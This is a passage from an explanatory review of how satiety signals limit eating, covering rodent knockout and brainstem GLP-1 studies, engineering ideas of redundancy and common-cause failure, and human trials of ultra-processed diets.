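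Losing the receptor is therefore not enough to make a rat obese. Other genes in OLETF rats may cause the overeating by themselves or prevent the rats from compensating for the lost signal. Fischer rats may also have some protection that OLETF rats lack. Blevins, Moralejo and colleagues (2012), in *Alterations in activity and energy expenditure contribute to lean phenotype*, concluded that changes in physical activity and energy use help keep the Fischer knockouts lean. A rat can thus have a normal weight even if other satiety signals have not fully made up for the lost one.

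| Animal | Meals | Daily intake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice without the GLP-1 receptor | Longer first meal at night, less eating later | Normal | Normal |
| Mice without the CCK1 receptor | Larger, but offset | Normal | Normal |
| Mice without CCK | More eating in the light, less in the dark | Normal | Normal |
| OLETF rats without the CCK1 receptor | Larger and not offset | High | Obese |
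| Fischer rats without the CCK1 receptor | Normal | Normal | Normal |

### Developmental compensation

An animal that never had a receptor may develop differently from one that loses it as an adult. Its other signals might grow stronger, or its brain might learn to rely on them more. If so, a mild effect in a knockout would understate how much a normal animal depends on the signal.

Knockout mice do adapt in some ways. Pederson, Satkunarajah and McIntosh (1998), in *Enhanced glucose-dependent insulinotropic polypeptide secretion and insulinotropic action*, found that mice without the GLP-1 receptor released more GIP, another gut hormone that stimulates insulin, and responded more strongly to it. This helps explain why their blood glucose was only modestly abnormal, but it isn't evidence that their satiety signals adapted too.

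The Fischer rats provide better evidence about eating. A drug that blocks the CCK1 receptor made normal Fischer rats eat more, while those born without the receptor ate normal amounts. Developmental compensation would explain this, but so would compensation within a day. If the drug made a rat eat 2 grams more in a short test and the rat then ate 2 grams less before the next morning, the short test would show an effect and the daily total would not, even without developmental compensation. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to remove a signal in adulthood and measure eating for weeks.

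An experiment on GLP-1 came close to this. Barrera and colleagues injected adult rats' brainstems with RNA that suppressed GLP-1 production, and the rats ate more and weighed more than controls for a long time. Mice born without the GLP-1 receptor keep a normal weight, so the result favours developmental compensation. *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* suggests that the brainstem surgery may instead have reduced eating and growth, and that suppressing GLP-1 only weakened this effect. The experiments also used different species.

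For CCK, however, compensation does not depend on changes during development, although such changes may still occur. The rats that McDougle and colleagues studied lost most of their CCK-sensitive vagal neurons as adults but still ate a normal amount of chow, so whatever kept their intake normal must have been available in adulthood.

Chow may also be an easy test, since the same rats overate on a diet high in fat and sugar. Their extra weight gain did not appear until the third week, so the Fischer knockouts' two weeks on a palatable diet may have been too short to reveal a similar effect.

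### Removing two groups of brainstem neurons

The brain's own GLP-1 comes mainly from two groups of neurons. The larger is in the NTS. The other is in the intermediate reticular nucleus (IRT), a nearby part of the brainstem, and contains about 31 per cent of the total. Activating the NTS group had strongly reduced eating in mice, but destroying it alone had given little evidence that it controls ordinary meals. Destroying it left about 30 per cent of the brainstem's GLP-1 and 20 per cent of the hypothalamus's.

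In *Brainstem GLP-1 neurons modulate physiological satiation and drive sustained weight loss*, Jiang, Skoug and colleagues (2026) suspected that the second group supplied the rest. They first traced both groups' connections. The NTS group receives signals from vagal afferents and from many parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus. The IRT group receives input from fewer sources, and none from the vagus nerve. Both send fibres to largely the same places, but activating the NTS group did not activate the IRT group. Although they traced inputs in only five mice, the results suggest two parallel channels that receive different information and act on largely the same targets.

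Next, the researchers used a virus to make these neurons produce a toxin, which killed all of the NTS group and most of the IRT group. They compared eight treated mice with eight controls on ordinary chow. After six months the treated mice were heavier. They ate more during the night, and their meals were larger and lasted longer. The number of meals and the intervals between them did not change significantly, so the mice did not make up for the larger meals by eating less often.

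Mice with fewer surviving GLP-1 neurons gained more weight, by about 6 percentage points for every 100 fewer neurons on the fitted line. Natural variation among the controls contributed strongly to this correlation, so it reflects more than the difference between the two groups. Jiang and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the number of neurons determines a mouse's weight.

Removing the NTS group alone had little effect and removing both groups had a clear one, which looks like redundancy. But showing that either group can replace the other also requires removing the IRT group alone, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. Suppose that losing the NTS group leaves meals unchanged and losing both groups enlarges them by 20 per cent. If losing only the IRT group also leaves meals unchanged, each group can compensate for the loss of the other. If it enlarges them by 20 per cent, the IRT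 group alone was limiting meal size, and the NTS group was not a backup for it.

A third possibility is that the total number of working neurons matters. The NTS group makes up more than two thirds of them, so destroying it should have a sizeable effect if the effect is proportional to the number lost. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only extreme changes in the number or activity of these neurons affect eating immediately, while moderate changes have small effects that accumulate as slow weight gain. The earlier experiments could have missed such small effects.

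The rats that lost their vagal neurons, by contrast, gained no extra weight on chow. The experiments used different species and methods, but the position of the neurons may explain the difference. Killing vagal neurons removes one set of inputs to the brainstem, whereas killing both GLP-1 groups removes cells that combine inputs from several sources and pass them on, so more than one channel may fail at once.

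### Repeated activation in lean and obese mice

Jiang and colleagues then made both groups of neurons sensitive to a drug and used it to activate them once a day for two weeks. On the first day, lean mice ate fewer and shorter meals, waited longer between them and lost 2.8 per cent of their weight. They did not make up for the lost food later that day. But after the fourth day, the drug no longer significantly reduced intake. Over the two weeks, treated mice ate about as much as controls, and their weight did not differ significantly.

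The neurons were probably still responding, because each dose shifted the lean mice's metabolism towards burning fat even near the end of the experiment. Something else probably restored their eating, as in West's rats, although the part of the response that controls eating could have become tolerant while the part that affects metabolism did not.

Mice that had become obese during six weeks on a high-fat diet received the same treatment. They ate less and weighed less than obese controls throughout the two weeks. The difference in cumulative intake became statistically significant on day 11, which fits an effect that kept building after the first few days.

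Fat stores may explain the contrast. A lean mouse that loses weight has little fat to spare, and its falling leptin should counteract the treatment. An obese mouse can lose the same amount and still have large stores. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that the difference in diet could be responsible instead. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the obese mice would eventually compensate.

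About 35 per cent of the neurons were active in obese controls, compared with about 10 per cent in lean mice from earlier studies. Mice on the high-fat diet also had more GLP-1 in the hypothalamus. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the system responds to obesity by acting against it. If so, its normal response was too weak to prevent the weight gain, though strong artificial activation of the neurons could still reduce eating.

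### Recording from the brainstem during a meal

Removing or activating neurons shows what they can do, but not when they act. According to the usual account of satiation, signals from the stomach and intestine grow as food accumulates, NTS activity rises with them, and eating stops when that activity is high enough. For a long time researchers could not check this directly, because movement made it hard to record from this part of the brainstem in awake, eating animals.

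*Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (Ly, Oh and colleagues, 2023) first examines NTS neurons that make prolactin-releasing hormone (PRLH) and reduce eating without causing aversion. When liquid food was infused into the stomach through a tube, the neurons' activity began to rise after about three and a half minutes, tracked the amount infused and peaked several minutes after the infusion ended, as the usual account predicts. When mice drank the same food, activity rose within seconds of the first lick and fell soon after each burst of licking ended. It reflected how much the mouse had drunk in the previous ten seconds and did not keep rising with the size of the meal.

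The fast response depended on the mouth. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, activated the neurons when mice drank it but not when it went straight into the stomach. In mice with a greatly reduced sense of taste, the response to glucose almost disappeared, but the neurons still responded to injected CCK and to fat. The signal for fat must therefore come through some other sense.

Ly and colleagues used light to activate the PRLH neurons only while mice were licking. The average burst shrank from 111 licks to 23, and the mice drank less. Activating the neurons between bursts had no effect, even though the mice received ten times as many pulses of light. The neurons therefore seem to set the pace of eating by shortening each burst.

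The GLP-1 neurons of the NTS, by contrast, responded to gut stretch, tracked how much the mice had eaten and reduced eating for tens of minutes. So at least one group of NTS neurons does what the usual account requires.

In a later preprint, not yet peer reviewed, the same laboratory recorded single cells across a much wider range of NTS neurons. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, gave mice the same amount of the same food at the same rate, either by mouth or through a stomach tube. The median cell took 97 seconds to respond to infusion and 4.8 seconds to respond to drinking. Activity followed the total amount infused but not the total amount drunk. When mice drank freely, 70 per cent of responding cells were active only while food was available, 25 per cent were active both then and afterwards, and 5 per cent only afterwards.

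This is hard to explain by differences in the gut, because food that a mouse drinks also reaches the stomach, and Ly and colleagues found similar amounts of fat in the stomach and intestine after drinking and after infusion. Yet in a test of both routes, 42 per cent of the responding cells responded only to the infusion. The brain may reduce its sensitivity to gut signals while an animal eats. If so, experiments that bypass the mouth would exaggerate the normal influence of those signals.

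Two further experiments tested whether the fast responses need the signals that earlier research had identified. Blocking the CCK1 receptor greatly reduced the response to infused fat but had no detectable effect on the response to fat that mice drank, or on how much of it they drank. Cutting the vagus nerve on the recorded side roughly halved the share of cells that responded to injected CCK, from 78 to 40 per cent, but did not significantly change the share that responded to drinking, which was 62 per cent before the operation and 55 per cent after it. The activity faded a little sooner after the food was gone, so gut signals may prolong responses that begin in the mouth.

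Some of the fast input comes from the oesophagus, since stretching it activated 36 per cent of the cells. Some comes from the forebrain, where neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus send signals to the NTS when a mouse licks food. When Ly and colleagues silenced this connection, mice ate 0.31 grams of chow in a test, compared with 0.17 grams normally, but drank no more water. The NTS therefore receives information about a meal from the forebrain as well as the gut, and the forebrain connection helps to limit how much mice eat.

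These recordings are evidence against the idea that NTS activity as a whole adds up signals from the gut until a meal ends, but signals could still accumulate in other ways. The GLP-1 neurons track the amount eaten, and a small group of neurons can have a large effect on behaviour. Neurons outside the NTS could also add up the brief signals from successive mouthfuls. The mice had fasted overnight and drank liquid food with their heads held still, so the balance between mouth and gut signals may differ in an ordinary meal.

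Signals from the mouth are also not enough to keep meals to a normal size, since sham-fed rats and monkeys overate. Ly and colleagues suggest that animals may learn to associate tastes with the nutrients that follow, so that signals from the mouth can predict what the gut will later detect. Such a prediction could easily be wrong for a new food. Drinking sucralose activated 61 per cent of the recorded NTS cells, about the same as the 58 per cent that responded to a complete liquid diet.

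## Redundancy, degeneracy and shared faults in biology and engineering

Mice without the CCK1 receptor keep a normal weight, perhaps because other satiety signals compensate. Engineers similarly add spare parts to machines so that they keep working when one part fails. Engineers have found that spares protect a system only to the extent that they do not fail together.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

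The first mathematical treatment came from John von Neumann, who asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, analysed networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. His basic method was to run three copies of a network and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent, then:

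probability that at least two copies are wrong = 3η² − 2η³

If three copies each err independently 1 per cent of the time, a perfect majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the vote's error rate is no more than three times that of a single copy, or 3 per cent here. If the three copies always err together, the vote is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

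The unit that takes the vote can also fail. Repeated voting can keep errors from building up only if each unit fails less than one time in six. If units fail more often than that, the output eventually becomes no better than chance. Some error remains even with more reliable units. If they fail 8 per cent of the time, for example, the error rate settles at about 10 per cent in the most favourable arrangement.

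To do better, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, a method he called multiplexing. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra units bring the bundle closer to fully active or fully inactive. Because the result no longer depends on one final unit, larger bundles can make a malfunction as rare as the designer wants, provided that each unit fails less than 1.07 per cent of the time.

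The bundles have to be very large. With units that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7 per cent of operations, and one of 10,000 wires in fewer than two in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical for the machines of his day, but not necessarily for a nervous system. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was still unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

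Multiplexing also depends on independent errors. Wires that branch from the same source carry the same error, so von Neumann added a step that scrambles the wires before the next vote. Without this step, errors can grow instead of cancelling out. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume each unit has a fixed chance of failing, regardless of its inputs and history.

That assumption fits a lost satiety signal better than a misleading one. If taste cells die at random, having thousands of them protects the sense of taste. But aspartame activates every healthy sweet receptor in the same way, so more receptors do not make the signal more accurate.

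### Redundancy and degeneracy

A backup of a different kind may avoid a fault that would disable two identical parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars. A second engine helps if the first breaks down, but contaminated fuel could stop both. Sails and oars depend on different things, so a calm day disables only the sails. Biologists call this degeneracy, which means that structurally different components can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. They often use "redundancy" more narrowly, to mean identical parts. *Networked buffering* notes that identical parts protect against a very specific kind of variation, such as the failure of one part or a higher demand for its output.

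Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way to measure the difference using mutual information. This is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The method is to disturb some of a network's elements and measure how much information they share with the output. Averaging over all groups of the same size k, in a network of n elements, gives:

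degeneracy = sum over k of [average information from groups of k − (k/n) × information from all n]

Redundancy is the sum of the information that each element shares with the output, minus the information that all the elements together share with it. Suppose a network has four elements that together share 2 bits with the output. Single elements share 0.9 bits on average, pairs share 1.5 and groups of three share 1.8. If information grew in proportion to group size, these averages would be 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Degeneracy is the sum of the differences, 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2 bits, and redundancy is 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 bits. Small groups can do much of what the whole network does, partly because their effects overlap.

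Neither number measures whether the output is correct. A network of satiety sensors could score highly on both even if every sensor responded to the same misleading feature of a food.

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. They also cited gene deletions that have no visible effect, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that an animal may be normal after a deletion either because other components have compensated or because the gene was not essential for the behaviour in question. An impairment after a deletion does not rule out degeneracy either, because a degenerate system does not always compensate for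 a loss.

Stomach stretch and CCK can each reduce eating, but they respond differently to water and to fat, so they are degenerate signals rather than identical spares. They are therefore less likely to share an error than two copies of one sensor. They are still not independent, because cutting the vagus nerve or removing leptin weakens both signals.

More generally, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano and the complex-systems researchers Jean Carlson and John Doyle described how a system that has become robust to its usual disturbances can be fragile to new ones. For example, foresters who cut firebreaks where lightning usually strikes protect most of the forest from lightning, but a campfire on the other side may burn an area without firebreaks. By the same reasoning, satiety signals could work well together on the foods an animal's ancestors ate and still fail together on a new one.

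The review *Degeneracy* suggests that engineers could use degeneracy as a design principle, though it adds that some of its claims need more research. Software engineers had tried something similar decades earlier.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, programmers working separately each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. Unlike copies of one program, these programs might not all make the same mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978.

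Supporters of multi-version programming generally assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each had a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

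Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested several million times. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. Six programs never failed, and only four failed more than one case in a thousand.

To calculate how often failures should coincide by chance, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent:

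P(none fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

With the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 127 cases in a million. Two or more programs actually failed in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of these eight failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

Shared teaching at one university cannot explain the joint failures either. In one million tests, one of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of those cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if the two programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.3.

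Some programmers made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot 180. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But a shared mistake does not always cause shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail.

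About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They doubt that the specification caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

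The result does not mean that voting was useless. From the published counts, one can calculate how a vote among three programs would have done on average, treating the vote as wrong whenever at least two of the three fail:

| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Vote of three, with the failures that occurred | 37 |

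Voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19, far less than the factor of more than 600 expected if the programs failed independently. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of voting, because two programs that fail the same case may get different parts of it wrong.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper was cautious about the experiment's scope. The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines, far fewer than most real-time systems. Most of the programmers were students with less than a year of outside experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

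More testing cannot easily show whether failures are independent in the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to reach that total.

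Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with producing many. The lower cost eases a major obstacle to the original method but does not make the versions' mistakes any more independent.

### The effective number of signals

The same problem arises when signals give estimates instead of right or wrong answers. Suppose the brain averages J estimates of a meal's energy, each with an error of variance σ². If r is the average correlation between the errors, the variance of the average is:

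variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)r] ÷ J

Independent estimates would give σ² ÷ J. The number of independent signals that would be just as accurate is therefore:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the formula for AI systems that score other systems' answers and traces it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

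Suppose someone should stop eating at 600 kcal but has already eaten 800. Four signals each estimate the total, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 200 kcal. The person keeps eating if the average estimate is below 600.

| Error correlation r | Effective number | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of eating on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 kcal | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 158 kcal | 10.3% |
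| 0.8 | About 1.2 | 184 kcal | 13.9% |

One signal alone would miss the limit 15.9 per cent of the time, so at a correlation of 0.8 the other three add little. Adding many more signals would not help much either, because as J grows, the effective number of signals approaches 1/r, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.25 at 0.8.

The formula has two limits that matter for satiety. It covers only errors that vary around zero, so it leaves out any constant bias that all the signals share. Also, r depends on the foods in the sample as well as on the sensors. Errors in the taste, stretch and CCK signals might be nearly unrelated across one diet and closely related across another.

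### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single event or fault disables several components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk that every component fails.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each of four satiety channels fails to register one food in ten. If the failures are independent, all four miss the same food with probability:

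0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or one food in 10,000

Now suppose that one food in 100 has a property that defeats all four channels. Each channel still misses one food in ten overall, so its separate failures must affect 9.1 per cent of the remaining foods. The probability that all four miss is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁴ ≈ 0.0101, or about one food in 100

The risk is about 100 times higher, although the shared property accounts for only a tenth of each channel's failures. Adding a fifth and sixth channel with the same property would leave the risk at about one in 100. Making the shared property half as common would nearly halve the risk.

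In this example, the correlation between any two channels' failures is only 0.09, so the effective number of channels is 3.1, meaning the four are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones. This number is a fair guide to the accuracy of their average but not to the chance that they all fail together.

Developing components separately does not reliably remove common causes of failure. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design to make those failures less likely. Such a search needs a standard outside the components. Some software engineers had proposed testing two programs by checking only whether they agreed, but that test would miss a mistake that both programs share. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem by using a reference program, though they acknowledge that it could have shared a fault with all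 the others.

### Ways of combining signals

The effect of a failure also depends on how the system combines its signals. An eater can continue after eating enough or stop too soon. Suppose each of four channels either signals "stop" or does not. Each misses 10 per cent of the meals that should end and gives a false stop signal in 5 per cent of the meals that should continue. The false signals are independent. The table shows how often two simple rules for combining the signals go wrong.

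| Rule | Eats on, independent misses | Eats on, with the common cause above | Stops too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if any channel signals | 0.01% | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| Stop only if all four signal | 34.4% | 32.4% | Less than 0.001% |

Stopping at any one of the four signals protects well against overeating, but a single false signal ends the meal early. Requiring all four makes early stopping unlikely, but the meal continues too long if even one signal is missed. The common cause makes the "any" rule about 100 times worse at preventing overeating. It slightly improves the "all" rule, because misses that coincide affect fewer meals in total.

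Averaging the signals, or adding them up and stopping at a threshold, lies between these extremes. Either method reduces the effect of an error in one signal, but not of an error that all of them share.

Losing a channel does no harm under the "any" rule as long as another channel works, but under the "all" rule it prevents the meal from ever ending. Actual eating follows neither rule. Sham-fed animals overeat despite tasting their food, which contradicts the "any" rule, and animals without the CCK1 receptor still end their meals, which contradicts the "all" rule. A rule that adds up the signals, with leptin changing how much each one counts, fits both results better.

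Engineers sometimes use a different rule, in which disagreement triggers a safe response. Two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. This rule works only if there is a safe state. An animal deciding whether to keep eating has no obvious equivalent, since stopping too soon risks hunger and continuing risks an energy surplus.

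The rules also differ in how a food could make people overeat. If any single signal could end a meal, the food would have to weaken all of them. If every signal were necessary, weakening one would be enough. If the brain adds the signals together, a food can enlarge a meal by weakening one signal a lot or several a little.

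## Foods that weaken several satiety signals at once

One food can weaken several satiety signals. A soft, dry, fatty snack supplies a lot of energy in a small volume, spends little time in the mouth and can be finished before much of it reaches the intestine. Switching between flavours of the snack also renews appetite, because satiety is partly sensory-specific. Most research on such foods concerns ultra-processed foods, the most heavily processed of the four groups in the NOVA classification. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* describes them as industrial products with additives that home cooks rarely use, and gives soft drinks, flavoured yogurt and most pre-packed meals as examples.

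The NOVA system classifies foods as ultra-processed based on how manufacturers make them, not on properties that satiety sensors can detect. A trial that compares ultra-processed foods with other foods therefore cannot show by itself whether ultra-processed foods weaken any satiety signals, or which ones.

### Energy density and stomach stretch

The stomach responds to volume, so food with more energy per gram supplies more energy for the same amount of stretch. A 500-gram meal supplies 500 kcal at 1 kcal per gram and 1,000 kcal at 2 kcal per gram. Removing water and adding fat both raise energy density. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025), the nutrition researcher Kevin Hall explains that manufacturers dry foods to prevent bacterial growth and extend shelf life, and that drying also concentrates the calories.

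The mouth often fails to detect extra energy from fat. Forde and de Graaf (2022), in *Influence of Sensory Properties in Moderating Eating Behaviors and Food Intake*, report that people distinguish levels of fat fairly well in mild-tasting food, but much less well when the food is strongly sweet or salty. In one experiment they cite, people ate about 2,100 kcal on a diet with 15 to 20 per cent of its energy from fat, and 2,600 kcal on an equally palatable diet with 45 to 50 per cent. The intestine responds strongly to fat, but evidently not strongly enough to prevent this difference. Fat also makes food quicker to chew and swallow, so energy density may not have been the only cause.

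### Texture and eating speed

Soft food needs less chewing, so people eat it faster. Forde and de Graaf give eating rates of 10 to 120 grams a minute for solid foods and up to 400 to 600 for liquids. People consumed about 30 per cent more of a liquid than of a semi-solid food, but the difference disappeared when a pump delivered both at the same rate. This suggests that people consumed more of the liquid because they consumed it faster.

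Eating quickly could increase intake by shortening the time that food stimulates the mouth, or by letting people swallow more before the intestine responds. Experiments with tomato soup support the first explanation. A pump delivered the soup at a constant rate, and people consumed about 9 per cent less when it stayed in the mouth longer and tasted saltier. Time in the mouth mattered more than salt. Because the delivery rate did not change, delayed feedback from the intestine does not easily explain the reduction.

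Late feedback could still add to the effect. The amount of energy someone eats before the intestine responds is:

energy eaten before feedback = eating rate × energy density × delay

If intestinal signals take ten minutes to affect eating, someone who eats 30 grams a minute of food with 1 kcal per gram takes in 300 kcal before the signals have any effect. At 45 grams a minute and 2 kcal per gram, the total is 900 kcal. Hall suggests that such a delay is one reason people overeat ultra-processed foods. This is plausible, but evidence that fast eaters eat more does not show that their intestinal signals arrived too late.

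Chewing may also change intestinal signals. *Study Spotlight Take-Away with Chef Dr. Mike*, a popular article, reports that people released more GLP-1 and CCK when they chewed the same amount of food 40 times rather than 15. If so, soft food weakens signals from both the mouth and the intestine.

### Reduced sensitivity after long exposure

Eating such foods for a long time might also make the vagus nerve and the brain less responsive. The evidence comes mainly from animals, such as the rats that became less sensitive to CCK on an experimental diet. In the conference abstract *EVIDENCE THAT IMPAIRED VAGAL SATIETY SENSING IN OBESITY*, Chakraborty, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) reported recordings from vagal fibres attached to the jejunum, the middle part of the small intestine, in obese mice that lacked leptin. These fibres had 70 per cent less resting activity than those of littermates with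 one working copy of the leptin gene, and responded 60 per cent less to CCK and 40 per cent less to stretch.

These mice were obese because of a mutation, so their weak responses could result from the lack of leptin rather than from obesity or diet. But Chakraborty and colleagues also soaked vagal neurons from healthy mice overnight in the intestinal contents of either obese or control mice. The neurons exposed to material from obese mice needed more than twice as much current to fire as the others. Something in the obese mice's gut can therefore make healthy neurons less responsive. The experiment does not show whether an unhealthy diet produces the same substance, or whether the substance occurs in people.

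*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a human trial of whether an ultra-processed diet affects how much people eat afterwards. The 27 participants followed two 14-day diets, one with 81 per cent of its energy from ultra-processed foods and one with none. Both diets had the same energy density and supplied only enough energy to keep weight stable. After each diet, participants ate as much as they liked from a buffet. SciTechDaily reports that they did not eat more overall after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, while those aged 22 to 25 did not, but both age groups were small.

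A more direct test would measure the satiety signals themselves. *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods* describes a study in which people ate almost only ultra-processed foods for 14 days, then had their hormones and appetite measured after a fixed number of calories. That is long enough to detect a rapid change, but perhaps not a gradual one like the rats' loss of sensitivity to CCK.

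| Signal | What may weaken it | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach stretch | High energy density | Good evidence of higher energy intake |
| Taste and touch in the mouth | Soft texture and short exposure | Good evidence of higher intake |
| Intestinal feedback | Fast eating | Speed raises intake, but the role of late feedback is uncertain |
| Sensory-specific satiety | Variety | Larger meals in many short experiments |
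| Vagal and brain responses | Long exposure | Little direct evidence; most comes from animals |

### The 2019 inpatient trial

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested whole diets on twenty adults who lived in a hospital research unit for 28 days. Participants spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. Both diets offered the same amounts of energy, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, sodium and fibre.

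People ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review, reports that about 280 kcal of the difference came from carbohydrate and 230 kcal from fat, while protein intake did not differ significantly. People gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* notes that participants rated the meals on both diets as equally pleasant and filling.

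The trial is strong evidence that the ultra-processed diet led people to eat more than the unprocessed one, but it does not show that processing was the cause. The two diets had similar energy densities only when drinks were counted. Without drinks, according to CSPI's *Hint*, the ultra-processed diet had about 2 kcal per gram and the unprocessed diet about 1. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster. There was no break between the diets, so the first could have affected intake on the second. PBS's *Ultra-processed foods make us eat more* adds that the difference in intake shrank slightly over time, so it might not have stayed as large in a longer trial.

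*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis, found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight at unprocessed meals but took in less energy. If food has half the energy density and people eat 1.57 times as much of it, they take in 1.57 × 0.5 = 0.785 times the energy, or about a fifth less. The extra food would therefore have made up a good part of the missing energy. People could also choose how much of each item to eat, so the energy density of their meals depended partly on their choices.

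### Trials that separate processing from other properties

*Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake* (Hamano, Sawada and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger effect in overweight and obese Japanese men, who spent one week on each diet with a two-week break between them. The men ate 813.5 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, which the researchers linked to less chewing. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* notes that the trial had only nine participants, who knew which diet they were eating. The men also ate less fibre on the ultra-processed diet, about 35 grams a day compared with 50. Because the diets differed in many ways, the trial cannot show that chewing caused the difference in intake.

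*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 55 adults in England who had a body mass index between 25 and 40. Each diet lasted eight weeks and followed the British government's healthy-eating guide. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about 0.9 kg for someone weighing 90 kg. Hall, a co-author, told Liebman in an interview that the minimally processed diet also had a lower calorie density, so processing is again not the only possible cause of the difference. People lost weight on both diets, which shows that eating mostly ultra-processed food need not cause weight gain.

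A trial by Preston and colleagues found no significant difference in energy intake between the diets. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* reports that 43 men spent three weeks on each diet and were assigned either adequate or excess calories. Assigning calories makes the trial a weaker test of how much people choose to eat. The trial also lacked an objective check on whether the men followed the diets at home.

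Processed and unprocessed meals can each be soft or hard, so Teo, Lim and colleagues gave 50 healthy adults four lunches that varied texture and processing separately. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, which describes a later 11-day trial, reports that intake at those lunches depended on texture rather than processing. People in the 11-day trial did not eat more later to make up for eating less of the meals whose texture slowed their eating.

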